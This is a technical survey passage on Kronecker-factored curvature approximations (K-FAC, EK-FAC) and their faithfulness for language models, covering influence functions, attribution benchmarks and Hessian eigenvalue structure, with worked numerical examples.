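2. At every position, draw a token from the model's predicted probabilities to serve as the label.
3. Backpropagate the loss on the drawn tokens and record g at every position.
4. Average aa' to get A, and average gg' to get B.

The drawn tokens serve only as labels, and the model still reads the original text. One draw per position is usual, since averaging over labels exactly would take a backpropagation pass for every logit. Merullo and colleagues collected A and B for the MLP matrices of the open language model OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens.

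Storing the two factors takes far less memory than storing the full Fisher block. A 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, a common size in models with about 7 billion weights, has 45 million weights, so its full Fisher block has about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries and takes up 8 petabytes in 32-bit numbers. The two factors have 4,096² and 11,008² entries, about 1.4 × 10⁸ in total, and take up about 550 megabytes.

### No curvature between weight matrices

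K-FAC gives each weight matrix its own block and sets everything outside the blocks to zero. In the earlier two-weight network with output w₁w₂, every entry of the Gauss-Newton matrix is 1, so one direction is sharp and one is flat. Setting the off-diagonal entries to zero leaves both weights with curvature 1 and removes the flat direction. Because K-FAC treats the blocks separately, each of its eigenvectors lies within one weight matrix, even if the mechanism it belongs to spans several.

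Martens and Grosse first built a version that keeps the curvature between layers, then simplified it because they knew of no efficient way to invert it. In a small digit classifier, the version with a separate block for each layer matched the fuller one poorly, but its inverse matched the fuller inverse reasonably well. This supports using the simpler version for training, which uses the inverse, more than for interpreting the matrix itself, because directions with small eigenvalues dominate the inverse while those with large eigenvalues dominate the original matrix.

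Dropping the terms between blocks has some theoretical support. Hong and colleagues cite a proof that, in randomly initialized networks with at most one hidden layer, these terms shrink relative to the terms within blocks as the number of output classes grows. The approximation would therefore suit language models, which choose among thousands of tokens, but the proof does not cover deep or trained networks.

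### Independent activations and gradients

Replacing the average of a product with the product of two averages is valid if the entries of aa' are uncorrelated with the entries of gg'. Martens and Grosse call this replacement "a major approximation" and doubt that any realistic assumptions would make it exact.

A single weight and two equally likely examples are enough to show K-FAC's error. If the pair (a², g²) is (1, 1) for one example and (4, 4) for the other, the true curvature is the average of 1 and 16, which is 8.5. K-FAC multiplies the averages of a² and g², both 2.5, and gets 6.25. If the pairs are (1, 4) and (4, 1) instead, the true curvature is 4, but K-FAC still gives 6.25. The true curvature minus K-FAC's estimate is the covariance between a² and g², which is 2.25 in the first case and −2.25 in the second.

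The activations and gradients are uncorrelated, because g averages to zero for any given input when the labels are sampled from the model. But the spread of g can still depend on the input. Martens and Grosse show that the error depends only on third- and fourth-order cumulants, which generalize covariance to groups of three and four variables. These cumulants are zero if the activations and gradients are jointly Gaussian. A feature that is absent from most tokens and strong in a few is far from Gaussian, so the approximation is least reliable for the kind of structure that interpretability researchers look for.

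Independence does hold in a network made only of linear layers and trained with squared error, because g is then a fixed matrix times the output error, and the sampled error has the same spread for every input. In a language model, nonlinear functions make the path from s to the logits depend on the input, and softmax makes the spread of the error depend on how confident the model is.

This may matter for memorized text. When a model gives one next token a probability near 1, the sampled label is almost always that token, and g tends to be small. If an activation pattern occurs mainly in such text, a² is large where g² is small, as in the pairs (1, 4) and (4, 1), and K-FAC overstates the curvature. This error would make memorized material look sharper than it is, so it would tend to hide memorization at the flat end of the spectrum rather than create false signs of it.

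### Weights shared across tokens

A transformer uses the same matrix at every position, so the gradient for a sequence is a sum of terms gₜaₜ', one for each position t. Multiplying the sum by itself produces a term for every pair of positions. K-FAC usually keeps only the terms that pair a position with itself, treating each token as a separate example. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues, 2023) calls this K-FAC-expand.

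The missing terms arise because attention lets one prediction depend on several earlier positions. Suppose a weight affects a prediction through two positions, each contributing a slope of 1. The total slope is 2, so its square is 4, but squaring the two slopes separately and adding gives only 2. If the slopes are 1 and −1, the true value is 0, but the separate squares still add up to 2. Pairs of slopes from different predictions don't cause this error, because the labels at different positions are sampled independently from the model, so the cross terms average to zero. No attention follows the MLP block of the last layer, so each position there affects only its own prediction, and treating positions separately is exact.

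Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that if tokens were correlated equally in all directions, treating them as independent would only rescale the result. But they expect the correlation to vary. Directions related to grammatical roles might be largely independent from token to token, while directions related to a text's topic would be correlated over long stretches. Treating tokens as independent can therefore change the order of the directions as well as their scale.

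K-FAC-reduce instead sums the activations and the gradients over positions before forming the two factors. It suits networks that make one prediction from a whole input, such as image classifiers. Eschenhagen and colleagues found that K-FAC-reduce took 70% as long as K-FAC-expand on a small GPT-2-style language model. They prove that each version is exact for linear networks with squared error in the setting it is designed for, but K-FAC-expand is not exact even for very simple transformers.

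### Eigenvectors as pieces of a weight matrix

Let uᵢ be an eigenvector of the gradient matrix B with eigenvalue λᵢ, and let vⱼ be an eigenvector of the activation matrix A with eigenvalue μⱼ. Kronecker products multiply factor by factor, so

(B ⊗ A)(uᵢ ⊗ vⱼ) = Buᵢ ⊗ Avⱼ = λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ ⊗ vⱼ)

Each pair of eigenvectors uᵢ and vⱼ therefore gives an eigenvector uᵢ ⊗ vⱼ of the K-FAC block, and its eigenvalue is the product of their eigenvalues. This vector has one entry per weight. Arranged in the shape of W, it is the matrix uᵢvⱼ', which has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same vector. Merullo and colleagues call these matrices weight components. For the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, 15,104 eigenvectors are enough to build all 45 million components.

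A weight component is much easier to interpret than a direction spread over a whole model. Applied to an input x, it gives uᵢ(vⱼ'x), so it adds uᵢ to the output in proportion to how much of vⱼ is in the input. Its K-FAC curvature is the average squared activation along vⱼ times the average squared gradient along uᵢ. A component is therefore sharp if the layer's inputs are often large along vⱼ and the loss is sensitive to changes in the output along uᵢ.

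Inputs can be large along vⱼ without carrying information. Since A averages aa' without first subtracting the mean from a, a large constant offset in the activations can dominate A's first eigenvector. The sharpest components may then reflect the offset more than any feature that varies from text to text.

Curvature also doesn't measure how much of the weight matrix lies along a component. That amount is the coefficient Cᵢⱼ = uᵢ'Wvⱼ, and W is the sum of all the components multiplied by their coefficients. If we ignore the slope of the loss, removing one component raises the loss by about ½Cᵢⱼ²λᵢμⱼ. The increase is 0.5 for a component with curvature 0.01 and coefficient 10, but only 0.005 for one with curvature 1 and coefficient 0.1. Removing a flat component can therefore raise the loss more than removing a sharp one, which is relevant to experiments that edit weights by removing the flattest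 components.

### What EK-FAC corrects

George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, introduced EK-FAC, or eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC. It keeps the eigenvectors and replaces each product λᵢμⱼ with a direct measurement:

sᵢⱼ = E[(uᵢ'g)²(vⱼ'a)²]

This is the average squared gradient along the component, which equals the Fisher block's exact curvature in that direction, apart from sampling error. In the example with a single weight, EK-FAC gives the correct values, 8.5 and 4. The correction takes another pass over the data to rotate each gradient matrix into the new basis, square its entries and average them.

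George and colleagues prove that, for these eigenvectors, EK-FAC's eigenvalues give the smallest possible total squared error over the entries of the block. Rotating a matrix does not change this total, so they write the true block in the basis of these eigenvectors. In that basis, EK-FAC matches the diagonal entries exactly, and the off-diagonal entries contribute the same error whatever the eigenvalues are. K-FAC uses the same eigenvectors, so EK-FAC is never worse than K-FAC by this measure.

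Those off-diagonal entries are also why EK-FAC cannot correct the eigenvectors. Suppose the components u₁v₁' and u₂v₂' each have curvature 5, and the entry linking them is 3. EK-FAC gives two directions with curvature 5. The true eigenvectors are the sum and difference of the two components, scaled to length one, with curvatures 8 and 2. Finding them requires the off-diagonal entries, and a full table of those is as large as the original block.

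Each EK-FAC eigenvalue is the exact curvature in some direction, so it lies between the block's smallest and largest eigenvalues. The EK-FAC spectrum is therefore never wider than the true one, and it can miss very sharp and very flat directions that mix several components. The plain K-FAC spectrum can be either too wide or too narrow.

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion weights to estimate which training passages most affected an output. This calculation requires the inverse of the curvature matrix. They computed A and B by treating tokens as independent, then measured the corrected eigenvalues with the exact gradients, summed over each sequence. The eigenvalues therefore account for correlations between tokens, but the eigenvectors do not.

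For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, storing the eigenvectors and corrected eigenvalues takes M/P + P/M + 1 times as much memory as the layer's weights. For the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, this is about four times. Grosse and colleagues also split the approximation into blocks within each layer to save memory in their largest models.

They covered only the MLP weights and treated the attention weights as fixed. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) gives some idea of what this omits. In a small language model, attention weights made up 25% of the weights analyzed and contributed 14.5% of the total influence.

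Researchers disagree about whether the correction is worth another pass over the data. Hong and colleagues found that wrong K-FAC eigenvalues caused most of the error in small digit classifiers. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) used plain K-FAC on GPT-2-type models because the correction had not clearly improved results. Merullo and colleagues also rank components by the uncorrected products, so a component may rank too low in their spectrum if its activations and gradients tend to be large on the same tokens.

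### Structures that rank-one components split up

The sharpest direction in the example with curvatures 8 and 2 is (u₁v₁' + u₂v₂')/√2, which has rank two, so no K-FAC or EK-FAC eigenvector can equal it. The same is true of any mechanism with rank above one. If a matrix copies 100 independent dimensions of its input to its output, the copying has rank 100 and takes at least 100 components to express.

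Even a rank-one mechanism can be spread over several components. If it reads from (v₁ + v₂)/√2 and writes to (u₁ + u₂)/√2, it is the sum of four components, each with coefficient ½. All the components of a matrix share one set of perpendicular input vectors and one set of perpendicular output vectors, so features that overlap, or that outnumber the dimensions, cannot each have a component of their own.

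Eigenvectors also become arbitrary when eigenvalues are equal. Consider a layer with two inputs and two outputs. In half the examples, a is (1, 0) and g is (1, 0) or (−1, 0). In the other half, a is (0, 1) and g is (0, 1) or (0, −1). Two of the four weights have curvature ½ and the other two have none. But A and B are both half the identity matrix, so any two perpendicular vectors are valid eigenvectors. EK-FAC recovers the right curvatures if it uses the original axes, but if the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, it gives ¼ for all four components, as K-FAC does.

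Eigenvalues are unlikely to tie exactly in practice, but small ones can be so close that a different sample of text gives noticeably different eigenvectors. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that numerical problems may affect their smallest eigenvalues. When they compare memorized and ordinary text, they group eigenvectors into broad bands, such as the top 10% and the bottom 50%, which makes the results less dependent on any single eigenvector.

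## How faithful the approximations are

An approximate curvature matrix can have accurate eigenvectors and inaccurate eigenvalues, or the reverse, and an error that ruins one use of the matrix may be harmless in another. Researchers can compare an approximation with the exact Hessian in small networks, but in large ones they rely on indirect checks, such as multiplying the Hessian by a random vector or testing how well the approximation performs on a task.

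### Curvature between layers

K-FAC assumes that curvature between layers is negligible. Granziol and Juarev tested this on two language models. They drew a random vector v with one entry per weight and computed Hv. For each transformer layer, they set the entries of v outside that layer to zero, multiplied the resulting vector by H, and compared the two products within the layer. If there were no curvature between layers, the products would match, giving a relative error of 0 and a cosine of 1.

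| Model and text | Layers | Average relative error | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6 billion weights, Wikipedia articles | 28 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek coder, 1.3 billion weights, fine-tuned on coding problems | 24 | 1.21 | 0.004 |

Granziol and Juarev conclude that block-diagonal approximations can fail catastrophically. In the DeepSeek model, the only exception was the last layer, which had a much higher cosine than the others.

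To interpret these numbers, write x for the part of a layer's result that comes from its own weights, and y for the part that comes from all the other layers. The full product is x + y, and the second product is x alone. The entries of v are independent and as likely to be positive as negative. Reversing the signs of all the entries outside the layer turns y into −y and leaves x unchanged, so x'y is as likely to be positive as negative. If many directions contribute to the curvature, x'y is also small compared with the lengths of x and y, which makes the two vectors nearly perpendicular. It follows that

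cosine ≈ ‖x‖ / ‖x + y‖

(relative error)² + cosine² ≈ 1

The Qwen figures fit this rule. A cosine of 0.31 in every layer would imply a relative error of 0.95, and allowing for the reported spread between layers lowers this to 0.94.

The squared cosine estimates what fraction of the sum of squared Hessian entries in a layer's rows lies within the layer's own block. For the Qwen model, the average is about 11%. If all entries were equally large, it would be 1/28, or 3.6%. Squared entries are therefore about three times larger on average within a layer than between layers, but the entries between layers are 27 times as numerous, so they make up most of the total.

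The DeepSeek figures do not fit. When a vector x approximates x + y, the squared relative error is 1 + r² − 2r × cosine, where r is ‖x‖ / ‖x + y‖ and the cosine is between x and x + y. A relative error of 1.21 and a cosine of 0.004 give an r of about 0.7, so the cosine should also have been about 0.7. If the products were exact, the cosine could be near zero only if the other layers' contribution offset the layer's own in almost every layer, which the sign symmetry makes very unlikely. The expected match between the cosine and r breaks down when a few eigenvectors dominate the Hessian, but the cosines would then vary widely between layers, and their standard deviation was only 0.13.

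Numerical noise is a more likely explanation, because two products that consist mostly of unrelated rounding errors have a cosine near zero. The reported figures imply that the full product had a length of about 0.004 per layer. Granziol and Juarev put the typical error of a finite-difference product at about 0.01 in bfloat16 and 0.00001 in 32-bit arithmetic. They used mixed precision in the fine-tuning experiment, so the errors may have been larger than the products. The Qwen products, at about 0.09 per layer, were well above either level. This check is not in their paper and relies on averages over layers, so it can only cast doubt on the DeepSeek result. Repeating the measurement in 32-bit arithmetic with several step sizes would show whether noise was the cause.

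The Qwen result is more credible, but it concerns the Hessian, while K-FAC approximates the Fisher matrix, which equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. The difference between the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix may contain much of the curvature between layers. In ReLU networks, this difference contains only curvature between layers, so the Fisher matrix could be closer to block-diagonal than the Hessian. However, K-FAC also discards the curvature between weight matrices in the same transformer layer, which the Qwen test did not measure.

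Hong and colleagues measured the between-layer part of G directly in small digit classifiers. It shrank slightly during training but was much larger in networks with more layers. This suggests the approximation may be less faithful for language models, which are much deeper, although their larger number of output classes may help.

Large terms between layers matter less to methods that use the inverse. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) gives the usual explanation for Martens and Grosse's finding that the inverse Fisher is closer to block-diagonal than the Fisher itself. To predict the derivative for one weight from all the others, the derivatives in the same layer are far more useful than those in distant layers. The inverse reflects this kind of prediction, in which distant layers add little once the nearer ones are known. For example, take three weights and this matrix:

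| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Weight 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weight 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

The matrix entry for weights 1 and 3 is 0.25, but the corresponding entry of the inverse is exactly zero because weight 2 accounts for the whole relationship between them.

### Influence functions as a benchmark

An influence function estimates how leaving out one training example would change a model's behavior, without retraining the model. Suppose the weights minimize the average loss over N examples, and let gₘ be the gradient of the loss on example m. Leaving out that example changes the slope of the average loss by −gₘ/N. In a quadratic approximation, the minimum then moves by

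d = H⁻¹gₘ / N

If q is the gradient of a test output, such as the loss on a new sentence, that output changes by about q'H⁻¹gₘ / N. For large networks, researchers usually replace H with G and add a small constant, called damping, to every eigenvalue so that the inverse exists.

Influence functions are a practical benchmark for curvature approximations because their predictions can be checked by retraining without some of the data. Hong and colleagues used networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. They trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and varied the number of layers, their width and the length of training. For each setting, they drew 100 random subsets containing half the training data and trained 50 networks on each. They then measured the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outcomes.

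The prediction was repeated with five matrices, each after the first adding one approximation to the one before it: the exact Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix, the Gauss-Newton matrix with a separate block for each layer, EK-FAC, and K-FAC. The step to EK-FAC mainly adds errors in the eigenvectors, and the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC adds errors only in the eigenvalues.

The table gives their results for a network with eight layers of 16 units. An epoch is one pass through the training data. In each cell, the first number is that step's share of the added approximation error, and the second is its share of the total loss in attribution accuracy, both in percent.

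| Approximation added | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4 / 72 | 3 / 19 | 0 / 5 |
| Separate blocks for layers | 7 / 13 | 13 / 26 | 8 / 47 |
| EK-FAC eigenvectors | 30 / −2 | 27 / 30 | 51 / 9 |
| K-FAC eigenvalues | 60 / 18 | 58 / 24 | 41 / 39 |

Better approximations generally gave better attributions, but the error added by each approximation step poorly predicted how much accuracy was lost. After 10 epochs of training, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix added only 4% of the error but caused 72% of the loss in accuracy. At the same stage, switching to EK-FAC's eigenvectors added 30% of the error and slightly improved the attributions.

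The paper's abstract attributes most of the error and most of the lost accuracy to K-FAC's eigenvalues. In its tables, the eigenvalues account for most of the error in five of the eight settings, but for only 18% to 46% of the lost accuracy across all eight. After 1,000 epochs, the setting most like a finished model, the eigenvectors contributed more error than the eigenvalues, so more accurate eigenvalues would not have removed most of the error.

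Ignoring curvature between layers accounted for at most 22% of the error but caused up to 47% of the lost accuracy. Granziol and Juarev's concern therefore has some support in the case of the Gauss-Newton matrix as well.

The way Hong and colleagues measured error also affects these shares. They multiplied a training gradient v by the approximate inverse and then by the exact Hessian. The error is the squared distance between the result and v, divided by the squared length of v. If the true curvature in some direction is 0.1 and the approximation puts it at 0.01, the result is 10v and the error is 81. If the approximation puts it at 1, the result is 0.1v and the error is only 0.81. Underestimates therefore count far more than overestimates of the same proportion. This asymmetry doesn't affect a study that ranks directions by curvature, because both mistakes move a direction equally far on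 a logarithmic scale.

The team set the inverse of any eigenvalue smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude to zero instead of using damping, which would have limited the effect of underestimates. They acknowledge that they did not test other cutoffs.

A more direct test compares the eigenvectors themselves. Hong and colleagues took the sharpest 20% of eigenvectors in each exact block and measured how much the space they span overlaps with the space spanned by K-FAC's sharpest 20%. The overlap is 1 for identical spaces and about 0.2 for unrelated ones. It rose during training and was lower in networks with more layers. K-FAC's top eigenvectors may therefore be unreliable in deep models, though the networks tested were small and none was a transformer.

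*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) derives an error bound for EK-FAC that assumes exact eigenvectors. In the eight-layer network, such a bound would have left out 27% to 51% of the error.

### Correcting EK-FAC with exact products

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the EK-FAC estimate of G⁻¹q and makes it more accurate. Its algorithm, ASTRA, repeatedly multiplies the current estimate by G, compares the result with q, and uses EK-FAC to turn the difference into a correction.

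For example, suppose a model has a single weight with true curvature 8, EK-FAC estimates the curvature as 10, and q is 40. The right answer is 40/8 = 5. The algorithm starts from the EK-FAC estimate, 40/10 = 4. Multiplying 4 by the true curvature gives 32, which is 8 short of 40, so the algorithm adds 8/10 to get 4.8. Repeating this step gives 4.96.

The older method runs the same iterations without EK-FAC, so it needs one step size for every direction, and the sharpest direction limits that step size. If another direction is 1,000 times flatter, its part of the answer is about 10% complete after 100 iterations and takes about 3,000 to reach 95%. Stopping early therefore suppresses the flat directions. Dividing by EK-FAC's estimates puts the directions on a similar scale, and ASTRA needed only hundreds of iterations.

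In many settings, ASTRA's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the results of retraining, and averaging over several trained models often raised this to 0.6. For a convolutional network, the averaged predictions reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Better curvature estimates can therefore improve predictions substantially where EK-FAC fits poorly.

A method that is exact in principle may still give unreliable results. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, tried to invert the raw Hessian with conjugate gradients, an iterative method designed for matrices without negative eigenvalues. None of the ten training examples ranked highest after 10 iterations were in the top ten after 160.

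The empirical Fisher was stable but not very informative. When computed from m examples, it has at most m nonzero eigenvalues. In every other direction, the damped inverse only divides by the damping constant, so it makes no curvature correction in most of the weight space. The study used EK-FAC instead.

### Tests on language models

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model with sentences that had a particular property, such as a grammatical construction or a pair of names linked by a fact, and another without those sentences. They selected test questions that only the first model answered correctly. For each question they calculated every training sentence's influence on the correct answer, subtracted its influence on an incorrect one, and checked how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences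 had the property.

In the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the share reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but was at most 30% for reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself". Models trained on less text had a significantly higher share for these pronouns. For facts, the share was at most 35% with one training corpus and at most 26% with the other.

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions, and TrackStar, which uses a compressed empirical Fisher, did best on facts. A method with no curvature correction was consistently the weakest. So some curvature information helps, but keyword search sometimes helps more. For reflexive pronouns, BM25, a standard keyword search formula, found the right kind of sentence every time.

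EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction made almost no difference. In a comparison on 500,000 sentences per construction, it raised the average share of correct sentences by 0.2 percentage points at one level of damping and 0.4 at another. In a smaller comparison, the rankings with and without the correction had a correlation of at least 0.97. Merging the curvature correction and the gradient compression into one step, which takes less compute but is less exact, lowered the average share of correct sentences by about two percentage points.

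Damping may partly explain the contrast with Hong and colleagues' results. Without damping, changing an eigenvalue from 0.01 to 0.001 makes its inverse ten times larger. With damping of 0.1, the inverse changes only from 9.1 to 9.9. If K-FAC's errors lie mostly in eigenvalues smaller than the damping constant, correcting them will have little effect on attribution. The correction could still change the spectrum considerably, because the spectrum is computed without damping. A good attribution score for plain K-FAC is therefore weak evidence that its small eigenvalues are accurate.

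The results also depend on the assumption that sentences with the chosen property are the ones the model learned from. The model might learn reflexive pronouns partly from sentences like "The boy hurt his knee", which counted as misses. Among the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for facts in the Wikipedia-trained model, 66% mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. Removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, so the models had evidently learned many of the facts from other text. A low score could mean that the curvature estimates were poor, that influence functions fail generally, or that unexpected sentences really did influence the model.

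### Why attribution says little about the sharpest directions

Even perfect attribution would not show that an approximation had found the right top eigenvectors. With eigenvectors uᵢ, eigenvalues λᵢ and damping δ, the influence score (leaving out the factor 1/N) is

Σᵢ (q'uᵢ)(uᵢ'gₘ) / (λᵢ + δ)

Dividing each direction's contribution by its curvature reduces the weight of the sharpest directions, though larger gradients in those directions partly offset this. When labels come from the model's own predictions, the average squared gradient along uᵢ is exactly λᵢ, so that direction contributes λᵢ/(λᵢ + δ) on average to an example's influence on itself. This stays below 1 however sharp the direction is.

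Suppose a model has 100 directions with curvature 10 and a million with curvature 0.01, and the damping constant is 0.1. The sharp directions contribute about 99 to the score in total, and the flat ones about 91,000, so an approximation could lose all the sharp directions and barely change the score. Wang and colleagues found evidence of the same imbalance in real networks. When they restricted the calculation to different parts of the spectrum, they found that accurate predictions needed the low-curvature parts.

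Attribution benchmarks are more relevant to the flat end of the spectrum, where Merullo and colleagues look for memorized text, than to the sharp end. But even there, they don't confirm individual eigenvectors. When several directions have the same curvature, rotating them among themselves leaves the inverse matrix, and every influence score, unchanged. An approximation can therefore predict the effects of removing data very well even if none of its eigenvectors correspond to anything the model has learned.

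### How far a quadratic approximation holds

Even the exact Hessian describes the loss only near the current weights. Meterez and colleagues found that a quadratic built on G could replace the real loss for much longer late in training than halfway through. They also tested a milder approximation that linearizes the network but keeps the real cross-entropy loss, whereas the quadratic simplifies both.

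Their criterion requires the approximation to match the improvement in loss to within 10%, which is stricter than predicting the loss itself to within 10%. If normal training lowers the loss from 2.60 to 2.50, training on the approximation has to reach a loss between 2.49 and 2.51. The table shows how long each approximation met this standard, as a percentage of the full training budget. Each test covered only 10% of the budget, so the true range could be longer where the table lists 10%.

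| Batch size | Approximation | Started at 10% of training | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear network | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Quadratic loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 64 | Linear network | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| 64 | Quadratic loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | Linear network | 0.3 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | Quadratic loss | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 10.0 |

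The linear network and the quadratic approximation both failed almost at once early in training and worked well near the end. In between, the linear network stayed accurate for longer, so simplifying the loss function caused much of the quadratic's error. A likely reason is that the curvature of cross-entropy changes with the model's confidence, while the quadratic keeps it fixed.

The approximations succeeded late in training partly because of how the models were trained. In these runs the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, fell to a tenth of its peak by the end, so the weights probably moved less in the later tests. When the team instead kept the learning rate constant and averaged the weights over recent steps, the approximations tracked normal training very poorly.

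Meterez and colleagues trained on the approximate loss, then evaluated the resulting weights on the real one. Two runs can reach the same loss with different weights, so agreement shows that the quadratic is a good substitute for the real loss in training, but not that it accurately predicts the loss at any given set of weights.

This matters for experiments that edit a model by removing weight components. Training takes many small steps, and later steps can correct earlier errors, but an edit is a single jump whose length depends on the size of the components removed. K-FAC also adds its own errors to those of the exact Gauss-Newton matrix that Meterez and colleagues used. The simplest check is to remove components of different sizes and compare the measured change in loss with the change that the quadratic approximation predicts.

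## What theory says produces large and small eigenvalues

Gradients that point the same way on many inputs add up to a few large eigenvalues, and weight changes that don't affect the output produce eigenvalues of zero. These two effects are the main theoretical reasons to expect structure in a curvature spectrum, but they don't guarantee that an individual eigenvector corresponds to anything the model has learned.

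### One outlier per class

The Hessian of an image classifier often has about as many outlying eigenvalues as there are classes. *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (Papyan, 2019) traced these outliers to the average gradient of each class.

The explanation starts from the fact that the Fisher matrix averages outer products of gradients without first subtracting their mean. If a group of gradients has mean m and covariance Σ, its average outer product is

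mm' + Σ

The first term has one nonzero eigenvalue, ‖m‖², while the scatter in Σ is usually spread over many directions. Suppose m has length 1, and the scatter has an average squared length of 1, spread evenly over 1,000 directions. The scatter then adds 0.001 to the curvature in each of those directions, so the direction of m is about 1,000 times as sharp as any other.

With C equally common classes, the means contribute (1/C) Σ mₖmₖ', summed over the classes. If the means are linearly independent, this term has C nonzero eigenvalues, which equal the eigenvalues of the C by C matrix of inner products between the means, divided by C. Papyan could therefore predict the outliers by averaging gradients. The measured outliers were slightly larger than predicted because the rest of the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so adding it can only raise them.

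When labels come from the model's own probabilities, the gradients for any input average to zero, so an ordinary class mean would also be zero. Papyan therefore averages over the wrong labels only. In the earlier two-class example, when the right label has a probability of 0.99, sampling draws the wrong label 1% of the time, but those draws contribute 99% of the Fisher curvature.

*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) extends the explanation to the rest of the spectrum. The mean over all classes produces the largest outlier, and differences between class means produce the next C − 1. Means for each pair of true class and wrong label produce a small secondary bulk of roughly C² eigenvalues. The remaining variation between examples produces the main bulk of G. When Papyan subtracted the class-mean matrix from G for a ten-class image model, the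 ten outliers disappeared, and subtracting the pair means removed the secondary bulk. This is good evidence about the cause, because Papyan computed the subtracted matrices from averages rather than from G's eigenvectors. The outliers of the full Hessian also come from G, since *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) found none in the remainder.

Papyan also solved a simple case exactly. The model is logistic regression, a single weight matrix followed by softmax. Each class has its own input coordinate, whose average value is t for that class and 0 for the others, and every coordinate has noise of variance 1. The model gives the wrong labels a total probability α, split evenly among them. With 10 classes, 1,000 input coordinates, t = 10 and α = 0.1, Papyan's formulas give this spectrum:

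| Number of eigenvalues | Size |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.02 |
| 80 | 0.13 |
| 8,910 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

If t is 0, so that the inputs carry no information about the class, all the nonzero eigenvalues become 0.021.

K-FAC distorts this pattern. Within a layer, the mean gradient of a class is approximately the outer product of its mean activation and its mean output gradient. Suppose there are ten classes, the mean activations are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the mean output gradients. The true matrix then has ten eigenvalues of 0.1. K-FAC averages activations and output gradients separately, which pairs every class's activation with every class's gradient and produces 100 eigenvalues of 0.01, 90 of them from pairs that mix two classes. In an eight-layer network, Papyan found K-FAC's outliers badly misaligned with those of G. Computing K-FAC separately for each class and averaging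 the results gave a much closer match, especially in the deeper layers.

### Doubts about reading outliers as learned features

In a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens. Papyan warns that the pattern of bulk and outliers disappears when there are more classes than dimensions in a layer's features, even though the class means still exist. The small transformer that Meterez and colleagues studied has 8,192 possible tokens but vectors of only 1,024 numbers. Tokens also differ enormously in frequency, whereas Papyan's derivation assumes balanced classes. The outliers of a language model might reflect a few very common tokens, or broad groups of contexts, and there is no reason to expect one outlier per token.

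Papyan concludes that researchers should study class means directly instead of eigenvalues. This works when the classes are known, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the spectrum to discover unlabeled groups.

Outliers can also appear without learning. *Approximating Simple ReLU Networks based on Spectral Decomposition of Fisher Information* (Ho, Takeishi and Takeuchi, 2025) analyzes networks with one hidden layer of random, untrained weights, counting only the output weights as parameters. Three clusters of eigenvalues make up at least 97.7% of the Fisher matrix's trace, however many hidden units there are. With 10 inputs and 500 hidden units, these clusters contain 65 of the 500 eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue corresponds to the length of the input vector, the next ten to the individual inputs, and the other 54 to products of inputs divided by that length.

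These functions are simple and recognizable, but they come from the architecture and the input distribution. A natural control for any claim about learned structure is the same spectrum computed for an untrained copy of the model.

### Noise, bulk and spikes

Sampling error adds structure of its own. Random-matrix theory, which studies the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries, predicts what this error looks like. Suppose gradients vary equally in all of p directions, so that every true eigenvalue is 1. By a result known as the Marchenko-Pastur law, an estimate from n independent gradients has eigenvalues spread between

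(1 − √(p/n))² and (1 + √(p/n))²

With four gradients per dimension, the estimated eigenvalues range from 0.25 to 2.25, even though all directions are equally sharp. With 100 per dimension, they range from 0.81 to 1.21.

By this formula, the K-FAC factors that Merullo and colleagues computed from about 20 million tokens should be fairly precise. For a factor with 11,008 dimensions, if every true eigenvalue were 1, the estimates would range only from about 0.95 to 1.05. Neighboring tokens are not independent, so the real spread is probably wider. Even a small spread can thoroughly mix eigenvectors whose true eigenvalues are within a few percent of each other.

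Papyan describes a model of the full Hessian by Pennington and Bahri in which the eigenvalues of G follow the Marchenko-Pastur law and those of the remainder R follow a semicircle, as they do for random symmetric matrices. The semicircle is centered on zero, so some of R's eigenvalues are negative. Sampling noise in R shrinks as the dataset grows, which could explain why the negative eigenvalues of the 12-billion-weight Pythia model disappeared when Granziol used more text.

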